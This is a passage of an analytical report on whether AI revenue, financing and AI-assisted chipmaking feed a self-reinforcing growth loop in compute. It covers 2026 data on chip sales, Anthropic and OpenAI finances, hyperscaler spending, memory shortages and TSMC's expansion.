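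This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that the loop is already accelerating unchecked. It is weaker evidence that the loop is weakening, because 2023 was an unusual year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just sharply increased demand for AI chips, and Nvidia had just begun to sell a much faster one. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. The comparison is loose because that figure covers one company and measures the stock of computing power, but it suggests that today's growth rate may be close to normal.

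Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says this additional slowdown is not statistically significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations. Late in a generation, most growth comes from selling more chips, until a new model raises the compute in each one. Nvidia has begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, when the data end.

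Steady exponential growth is the simplest description of the period since 2024. It fits either a loop with a strength of exactly 1 or a weaker loop with growing outside money. A loop stronger than 1 might also look like this for a while if chip factories could not keep up with orders. Less than three years of data is too little to tell these cases apart. The three companies in the worked example were still within about 8% of each other after that long, and most of these chip estimates are uncertain by much more than that.

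Some companies' compute has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. But a company that outpaces the industry takes a growing share of the world's compute, which it cannot do indefinitely. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's.

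In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed construction plans for the known sites that could set a new record for computing power at a single site. It concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than its current trend through 2028. It expected the largest site at the start of 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 5 million on the trend line.

Rubin will probably raise the sales figures for a few quarters, as the H100 did in 2023. A temporary jump would not be good evidence of acceleration. For that, growth would have to stay above 2.5 times a year after the switch to Rubin was complete, and then rise again.

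## Whether AI revenue pays for more compute

Compute has grown quickly mainly because companies spend more on it every year. For premises 1 and 2 to hold, AI has to earn that money, and the money has to buy more chips and power. Some of the money now comes from customers who pay for AI, some from the profits of older businesses such as web search, and a growing share from lenders and shareholders.

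### OpenAI's flywheel

Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, described the loop as her company's business model in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She wrote that investment in compute leads to stronger models, more users and more revenue, that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation", and that the cycle "compounds". As evidence, she gave three years of figures that can be used to calculate revenue per gigawatt.

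| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

If extra compute caused all of the extra revenue, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute would be about 1. But compute and revenue would also rise together if revenue or investors' money bought the compute and the compute earned nothing extra. OpenAI's models also improved during those years, and many more people heard of ChatGPT. Friar firmly believes that more compute would have brought faster growth. This is plausible for a company that was short of compute, but three pairs of compute and revenue figures can't confirm it.

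The figures also leave out what the compute cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $6 billion on compute in 2024, when its revenue was about $3.7 billion. According to Sacra's *OpenAI Lacks Monopoly Profit Machine*, inference cost OpenAI $8.4 billion in 2025 and its gross margin was 33%. This means that after paying to serve its customers, OpenAI had about a third of its revenue left for research, training and everything else, and investors had to cover the rest of those expenses.

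Revenue from GPT-5 alone probably did not pay for OpenAI's next round of compute. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, in its four months as OpenAI's main model, probably did not earn enough to cover what the company had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. GPT-5 may still have been a good investment, because it attracted customers and investors, and some of the research behind it carried over to GPT-6.

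### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic comes closer to covering its costs from revenue. It published its accounts in autumn 2026, before first selling shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. A year of growth at 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold, while compute sold worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

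Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. Most of its net loss of $23.3 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that lenders can exchange for shares, and the notes rose in value along with the company.

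Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models. About 80% of this spending therefore went into future models, which is consistent with the flywheel account. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, or about $1.35 for every dollar of this spending. Anthropic claims more than two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, so it presumably uses a narrower definition or a more recent period.

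Outside investors paid for little of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. This is good evidence for premise 1, though it covers only one company in one very good year.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments on top of the $895.4 billion. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. The payments due within 12 months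 would take all of that, and the full $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue.

Anthropic can afford the first year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), it raised a record $81.3 billion from its share sale in November. To meet the later commitments, it needs much more revenue than it has now.

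Competition could make it harder for AI revenue to pay for more compute. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The effect is small so far, since revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI argues that cheaper AI increases total spending because it makes more uses worthwhile. It calls this the Jevons paradox, the observation that greater efficiency can increase consumption. But lower prices increase revenue only if usage grows faster than prices fall.

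### From a contract to a data centre

A developer doesn't need enough revenue to buy its chips outright. It only needs lenders to believe that its future revenue will cover the rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how this worked for a $50 billion build-out that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when it earned less than $9 billion a year. For the chips, the steps were:

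1. Anthropic agreed to lease more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems for five years.
2. Investors led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up just for this deal.
3. That company buys the systems in about 16 batches and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic uses them and pays rent, which repays the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold, and must cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

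The buildings are financed in a similar way. Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a programme that cost more than five times the annual revenue of its customer, Anthropic, and much of the deal came together before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. The terms are less encouraging, because the $4.5 billion of debt without Broadcom's support pays 8.5% interest, while most of the debt with it pays 5.75%. Some of this gap exists because the unsupported debt is also repaid last, but that debt is still the better measure of how far lenders trust Anthropic by itself.

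Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another large investor, want to finance more than 20 GW in this way through 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips would require about $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share of it, its promises would total about $580 billion, although it would not owe that much at any one time because developers would be repaying the earlier loans. Lenders would have to judge whether Broadcom could keep these promises if several developers failed together.

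The developer also has to be able to afford the rent. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes about $7 billion a year before interest. If a gigawatt of computing power brings in as much revenue as it did for OpenAI in 2025, the chips alone would use up two-thirds of that revenue, and the developer would still have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff.

### The hyperscalers outspend their cash flow

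In spring 2026 the four largest hyperscalers planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Their plans have barely changed since then, as *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts them at $720 billion to $740 billion after the third-quarter results. The four companies spent over $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

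Not all of this money becomes extra compute. In the spring, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion, or 13%, to higher prices for memory and other components. By October it had cut the plan to $170 billion, and it attributed the last $5 billion of the cut to other companies delivering capacity late. So premise 2 holds, but 1% more money buys less than 1% more compute when suppliers can't keep up.

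The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with capital spending at five companies, the four above and Oracle. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Epoch found spending growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

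That seems to have happened on schedule. Fitzgerald adds up free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The total fell from $151 billion over the 12 months to June 2026 to $62 billion over the 12 months to September. The third quarter of 2026 must therefore have been about $88 billion worse than the third quarter of 2025. Free cash flow averaged only $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, so the four companies together probably spent more than they generated in the third quarter of 2026, as Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each did individually.

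If both trends continued, the ratio of spending to cash flow would rise by 38% a year. One year after the crossover, the companies would need outside money for over a quarter of their capital spending, and a year later for nearly half. They have begun raising this money. Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares. The five companies issued $121 billion of US bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures quoted in scenarica's *The Crossover*.

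Even operating cash flow comes mostly from outside the loop. Google's search business brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, and most of that would exist without new data centres. For the loop to sustain itself, AI revenue would have to cover the spending over the assets' useful lives. Google spends about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment, which have a useful life of six years, and the rest on data centres that last seven to 40 years. If the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 in the same proportions, and the data centres last 20 years, depreciation on that year's purchases will be about $92 billion a year. If the servers and networking equipment are obsolete after three years, it rises to about $171 billion a year.

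By comparison, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion a year in February. If the servers last six years and all of this revenue went toward replacing them, it would be roughly enough to replace one year's purchases by the time they wear out. AI earns more than this comparison shows, because the hyperscalers have other AI customers and use AI in their own products. But power, staff and interest are additional costs, and the hyperscalers expect to buy considerably more in 2027.

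### When sellers fund their customers

Some of the money spent on compute comes from the companies that sell it. In the simplest case, a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on that company's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip company reports $10 billion of sales, but it ends up with $3 billion less in cash and $10 billion of shares in the developer. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares, and nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything.

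The Decoder reports that critics call the partnership between Nvidia and OpenAI a textbook case of circular investment. Amazon has a similar relationship with Anthropic. According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon's new investment can cover at most a quarter of that spending, so the rest must come from customers or other investors.

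Such deals supply real chips that can serve paying customers, and a supplier may know better than a bank whether a developer is worth backing. But the deals make demand look more independent than it is, and they concentrate risk. If the developer fails, the chip company loses both a customer and the value of its shares in the developer. Broadcom's guarantee has the same effects but is less visible, because it costs Broadcom little until a developer stops paying.

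### Is it a bubble?

People usually call a boom a bubble when investors pay far more for assets than the assets will ever earn. One argument that the AI build-out is a bubble compares it to a leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money and rely on its profits to repay the debt. Dubach argues in *AI Capex Arms Race* that the bet fails if the assets earn too little, borrowing becomes more expensive, or the profits arrive too late. He also considers the possibility that the cost of inference falls 100-fold before the owners have written off their data centres. Customers would gain, but the owners might be left using expensive hardware to sell a very cheap product.

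Valuations also assume much growth in revenue. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at gross margins of 40% to 50%, to justify a valuation of $965 billion. That revenue is five to seven times its current pace. Investors briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November.

The best argument against the pessimists is that customers are using the capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had risen 48% and Google Cloud's had more than doubled. By contrast, less than 3% of fibre-optic lines were in use after the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies,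 thinks recent revenue justifies the spending and called the pessimists' case "garbage".

Thill's case is strong for data centres that already exist, but weaker for those that companies have only ordered. Cloud companies count long contracts as future sales, and many of these contracts are with AI developers. Anthropic alone has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Those contracts are good evidence of future demand only if Anthropic's customers keep buying, and most of them haven't promised to. Whether the boom is a bubble therefore depends mostly on AI revenue over the next few years, which is still unknown.

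### How the loop runs backwards

A reversal would probably start with customers. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud computing regardless of how much its customers use. If customers cut their spending by a fifth, Anthropic's revenue would fall from $68 billion a year to about $54 billion, but it would still owe the $70 billion due within 12 months.

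Lenders would then demand higher interest rates. If the investors who accepted 5.75% on $24 billion of the chip loans had required the 8.5% that unsupported lenders receive, the annual interest would be about $2 billion instead of $1.4 billion. Some planned data centres would no longer be worth building at the higher rate, so developers would order fewer chips.

Developers could also end existing agreements where the contract allows. Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Falling orders would hurt chip companies' profits and share prices, which would make their guarantees less valuable to lenders. With less compute, developers would train weaker models than they had planned, and revenue could fall short of expectations again.

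Two things would slow the fall. Anthropic and the largest hyperscalers can keep paying for a while from their large reserves, and cancelled orders would make compute cheaper. Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term compute, so lower prices might even restore its profits if its customers stayed.

There are signs of strain, but none yet of a reversal. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, losing $500 billion of market value, because its third-quarter earnings and revenue missed forecasts. The company still expects to increase its capital spending significantly in 2027. Anthropic went public in November, when US share indexes were at seven-month lows, yet its shares closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

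### The size of the economy

Even with enough revenue and willing lenders and shareholders, spending on compute can't grow much faster than the economy forever. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that investment in computing infrastructure was about 1.5% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of about 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. AI accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of the 1.5%.

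If this investment grows by 70% a year, as the hyperscalers' capital spending has, while the economy grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, its share of GDP grows by about 62% a year.

| Early in | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5% |
| 2027 | 2.4% |
| 2028 | 3.9% |
| 2029 | 6.4% |
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2032 | 27% |
| 2034 | 71% |
| 2035 | over 100% |

If the table started from AI's 0.8% alone, it would reach each figure only about 16 months later. The trend must therefore break well before 2035, and probably much sooner. Earlier investment booms in general-purpose technologies typically peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP, according to Goldman Sachs research that AskFuzz summarises. In the table, the share passes 5% in the second half of 2028.

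Forecasters already expect AI investment to grow more slowly. Goldman Sachs, which measures this investment more broadly, projects that it will rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. That would be a record, but only about 37% more than in 2026, half the current growth rate.

AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow faster. But even if AI doubled economic growth to 10% a year, investment growing at 70% a year would exceed GDP by the end of 2035. The spending trend can continue only if the economy starts to grow almost as fast as the spending, which would itself be explosive economic growth.

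If spending on compute grew only as fast as the economy, at 5% a year, and compute per dollar kept rising at its current 30% a year, companies would still buy about 37% more compute each year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine how a compute slowdown would affect AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from the research group METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take skilled people an hour. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

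In their model, time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms, the methods that turn compute into a trained model. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The growth rate of time horizon, g(Y), then depends on the growth rate of compute for research and training, g(C):

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(C)

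Here γ is the elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute. The fraction λ/β measures how well experiments improve algorithms. λ is larger when extra experiments help more, and β is larger when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. If these numbers stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. The models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope fitted the data well, explaining about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. The slope flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

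They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend. In OpenAI's past data, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so if compute growth slowed to 37% a year, time horizon would take about 27 months to double instead of seven.

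These delays depend on the assumption that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms. The METR paper that introduced the time horizon trend, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that limits on compute would slow progress only somewhat, because developers would put more effort into algorithms. It also predicts faster progress once AI can replace human research engineers. AI could then keep improving quickly for a time after spending on chips levelled off, although the loop between money and hardware would no longer be the cause.

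## Whether AI speeds up the making of chips

More money buys more compute only if the chip industry can expand, and rising memory prices have already absorbed part of the hyperscalers' spending. AI could ease this limit by taking over some of the work of designing and making chips. Better AI would then lead to more compute by helping to produce chips, as well as by earning revenue to buy them.

### Two hardware loops

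Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two such loops. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and existing factories make them instead of older ones. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | All labour in building and running chip factories, including mining and transport |
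| Time for one turn | Months to adapt the factories, then many months to print the chips | Years, because it requires new factories |
| Room before physical limits | About a million-fold | About 100,000-fold on Earth, and a further billion-fold with all the sun's energy |

The delays vary a lot within each loop. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but if ASML invents a better lithography machine, it has to build the machines and chipmakers have to install them before they can print chips with them. Forethought doubts that the slowest steps will set the pace, because AI would take over the quick steps first and the resulting progress would shorten the slower ones. This holds only if better AI can shorten delays that come from pouring concrete and assembling machines.

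Forethought expects AI to take over chip research before chip production, since research is mostly thinking and production needs advanced robots. AI would probably take over chip research later than AI software research, because many chip experiments have to happen in a laboratory and much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice, which leaves little data for training a model.

The estimates of physical limits come from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). The estimate for chip technology is based on energy efficiency. Today's chips do about 10^13 calculations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. A simple calculation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases at least eight bits, or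 about 10 with the intermediate steps. The ceiling is therefore about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, some three million times today's level, but chips of the present kind could improve only about 200-fold.

Compute per watt at the largest sites has improved by roughly 40% a year. At that pace, chips would use up the 200-fold improvement in about 16 years and reach Landauer's limit in about 44 years.

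Davidson and his co-authors estimate the limits to growth in chip production from the energy available. They estimate that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these allow 300,000-fold growth. Capturing all the sun's output in space would allow about another billion-fold. They call this a rough research note and deliberately leave out regulation and other human constraints. Limits this distant are unlikely to stop the loops soon, but they don't make the loops any faster.

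One commenter on the research thought that the chip production loop would in practice look more like AI labour growing the whole economy, since more chips would at least need more energy too. The commenter still expected automating chipmaking to cause most of the acceleration. The authors agreed and said they had explained this badly. They also accepted the commenter's point that the cost of chips limited compute more than energy supply did, so cheaper manufacturing would help even if chips became no more efficient.

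### What companies report about chip design

Getting an advanced chip ready to manufacture costs over $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Engineers first choose an architecture and describe the circuits in code. They then check that the code does what it should, a step called verification, and turn it into a physical layout. Finally, they send the layout to the factory, which is called tape-out. Mistakes found after tape-out are expensive to fix, because a new set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuits, can cost more than $30 million.

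Google's first well-known success in this area was AlphaChip, a layout system that divides the chip into a grid and learns by trial and error where to put each large block of circuitry. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that it takes hours to do what took people weeks or months, and that Google used its layouts in three successive generations of TPUs. Other researchers questioned whether it was better than older methods, and *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) rejects their scepticism as unfounded. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with a new approach but criticises how much practice it needs. Even if Google is right, placing the blocks is only one step in a long process.

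AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, uses a language model to propose programs and automatic tests to select the best. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. Another of its programs recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. This is a real gain, but the world's stock of AI compute currently grows by that much in about three days. By May 2026 AlphaEvolve was a regular tool in TPU design, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, praised one of its circuits as "counterintuitive yet efficient", but this does not measure the circuit's efficiency.

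Nvidia reports a more dramatic saving. When it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to adapt a library of 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports that this used to take eight engineers about 10 months and that an AI system now does it in one night on a single GPU. But a large project with 300 people working for two years takes 7,200 person-months, so saving these 80 would reduce the work by only about 1%.

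Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, also said that AI finds some circuits that are 20% or 30% better than human designs. He thinks AI is still a long way from designing a chip without people, and said that verification is the step that takes longest.

Companies that sell chip-design software say they can speed up verification. Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* reports that Synopsys claims to reach verified circuit code "up to 50x" faster. That figure is a best case, and Synopsys has an incentive to choose a flattering one because it sells the software.

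### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The most complete example of AI-assisted chip design is Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from its own models. The company believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of this type, and says the chip strengthens its flywheel (a self-reinforcing cycle).

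The nine months leave out the early work. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the count starts at the first circuit code, and that OpenAI had an architecture concept in late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025, which is still very quick for a new team.

It is harder to say how much of the speed came from AI, because nobody has designed the same chip without it. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said his engineers start hundreds of agents to verify circuits, fix their timing and make them smaller, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* says it is unclear whether the companies used AI extensively. Shan and his co-authors think AI sped up the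 work, but also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very good team.

OpenAI compared some individual circuits designed with AI's help with human versions. The unit that multiplies matrices, which is the main calculation in AI, was 10% smaller, and another calculating unit was 8% smaller. If the matrix units took up half the chip, a 10% saving would free 5% of its area. Compute per dollar normally improves by about 30% a year, so this saving would equal a little over two months of ordinary progress.

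AI made a bigger difference to the software that runs on the chip. OpenAI's internal system wrote some of the chip's core routines, which run 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. Software improvements like these can be deployed without waiting for new chips to be manufactured.

Jalapeño's schedule also gives a realistic length for one turn of the chip technology loop. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the chips arriving at the end of the year, about 41 months after the first hiring. Design took only 16 of those months, so even if AI had done all of it overnight, the other 25 would have remained.

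New chips can still come out more often than every 41 months, because companies start work on the next generation before the last one is in production. OpenAI already plans two more. Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), so OpenAI still needs Nvidia for that.

### Published tests of AI designers

Two sets of published experiments show more directly what AI agents can do without engineers. The first comes from Verkor, a company that builds such agents. In December 2025, its system designed a simple processor in 12 hours. Five months later, a second version using newer models handled tasks 80 times as large. Working from about a page of instructions, it spent 80 hours designing VerTQ, a small accelerator for running language models.

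The details given by Krishna and his co-authors at Verkor show that VerTQ is far from a commercial AI chip. Nobody has manufactured it. The agent produced a layout for a reprogrammable chip but tested the design only in simulation. VerTQ would cover an estimated 5.7 square millimetres in an older TSMC process. Jalapeño's main die has more than 100 times that area and is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one go. The agent had instructions not to handle error conditions, and a shortage of servers limited the full simulation to very short texts. Even so, Verkor reports far more than fivefold progress in five months, which would already have been impressive.

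In the second experiment, described in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, academic researchers Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose coding agents to take a small open-source processor from circuit code to finished layout with commercial design software. They tested three kinds of agent and four models. Specialist instructions helped the agents understand individual steps but did not make them complete the whole process reliably. Many failures in the layout stage had simple causes, such as a command that worked only in a different version of the software.

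Verkor built its system around chip design, while Deng and colleagues tested general agents, which probably explains much of the difference. It also looks like better tools and newer models can fix mismatched commands. But reliability matters more in chip design than in most programming, because a software update can't repair a badly printed circuit. Verkor also writes in its first paper, *Design Conductor* (2026), that an agent has to handle every step up to tape-out, or the steps left to people will become the bottleneck.

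### AI inside the chip factory

Light spreads out as it passes the edges of a mask, so engineers have to distort the mask's pattern to get the right shapes on the silicon. Calculating these distortions takes an enormous amount of computing. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves the work from ordinary processors to GPUs. In 2024, TSMC found that cuLitho made the calculation 45 times faster for one type of pattern and almost 60 times faster for another, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's 'cuLitho' Computational Lithography Adopted By TSMC and Synopsys For Production Use*.

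NVIDIA now gives a much smaller figure for TSMC, saying that cuLitho improves cost-effectiveness or completion time by 20% to 50% for the same total cost of equipment. This figure is the better guide to cuLitho's economic value, because a calculation that runs 50 times faster on far more expensive machines isn't 50 times cheaper. Most of the improvement comes from faster chips rather than better AI.

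TSMC also uses AI to control manufacturing processes, schedule work in its factories and find defects a few nanometres across, as NVIDIA (2026) announced in June. This could increase production sooner than a new chip design, since a factory that makes fewer faulty chips gets more working chips from the same machines. But if 80% of a factory's chips already work, eliminating every fault would increase its output of working chips by only a quarter.

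Building factories takes up most of the time in the chip production loop, and none of these tools does that. For now, people build the factories, and the industry's expansion depends on how quickly they can do so.

### Memory, packaging and lithography

Memory has been the clearest bottleneck in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports the research firm Counterpoint's estimates for DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers. Makers' revenue in the third quarter was nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4%.

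Buyers therefore paid about 4.7 times as much for 4% more memory, and the average price rose about 4.5-fold. Over that year, 1% more spending bought well under 0.1% more memory. The price rose mainly because factories could not produce much more, though some of the rise may reflect a shift towards the more expensive stacked memory in AI chips.

AI companies could still have increased their own memory supply by more than 4%, because they can outbid the makers of phones and laptops for a larger share of what the factories produce. That lets AI compute grow faster than the memory industry for a while, but it leaves less memory for everyone else. This can't continue once AI has taken most of the supply.

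The shortage had not eased by the summer. Han (2026), in *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026*, reported that waits for DRAM had grown longer and contract prices had risen further, even though demand for finished electronics was uneven. An analyst firm quoted in TechRadar's *'The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage'* believes the shortage could get much worse in 2027.

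High prices also encourage engineers to use less memory. In March 2026 Google announced TurboQuant, a method that compresses the data a language model stores temporarily while it reads and writes. VerTQ, the accelerator that Verkor's agent designed, implements this method in hardware and shrinks that data 4.3-fold. According to Krishna and colleagues, Google's announcement moved the share prices of leading memory makers. But the model's weights still need as much memory as before, and customers may run more long tasks if they become cheaper.

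The industry depends heavily on TSMC for advanced processors and packaging. In *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call, Zhang (2026) reports that TSMC already packages chips on a base five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, believed that no other company could do this yet. TSMC is developing versions nine and 14 times that area. Larger packages put more processors and memory side by side, but make it harder for customers to switch to another supplier when TSMC has no spare capacity.

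TSMC in turn depends on ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML's newest type, High-NA, collects light over a wider angle and can print finer details. TSMC plans to adopt it only in 2030, later than some competitors, because Wei expects the technology to be mature and affordable by then. So even if AI helped ASML invent a better machine in 2027, it might not affect the supply of chips until the 2030s. Governments that can restrict ASML's exports also have an obvious place to intervene.

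### From shortage to new factories

A shortage raises chip prices, which slows the build-out in a balancing loop. But higher prices also increase suppliers' profits, giving them the money and a reason to expand, so the shortage later increases supply.

TSMC is already responding with nearly 25 construction projects. It plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, plus five or six abroad. Its capital spending for 2026 is a record $60 billion to $64 billion. Zhang reports that forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These forecasts are 21% to 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 range. Asked about capacity, Wei said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others.

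TSMC's budget has responded less quickly than its sales. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its spending plan unchanged. TSMC has good reason to be cautious, because it will own the new factories for decades, while its customers' orders depend on AI revenue that nobody can predict that far ahead.

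Even at best, new capacity takes well over a year to build. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional factory in Tainan, Taiwan, and it expects production to begin there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. That is about as fast as the industry can go, and TSMC already has suppliers and experienced staff in the area. In Arizona, TSMC has finished the building for its second factory and is installing the machines. Production there is now due to start earlier than planned, but still not until the third quarter of 2027.

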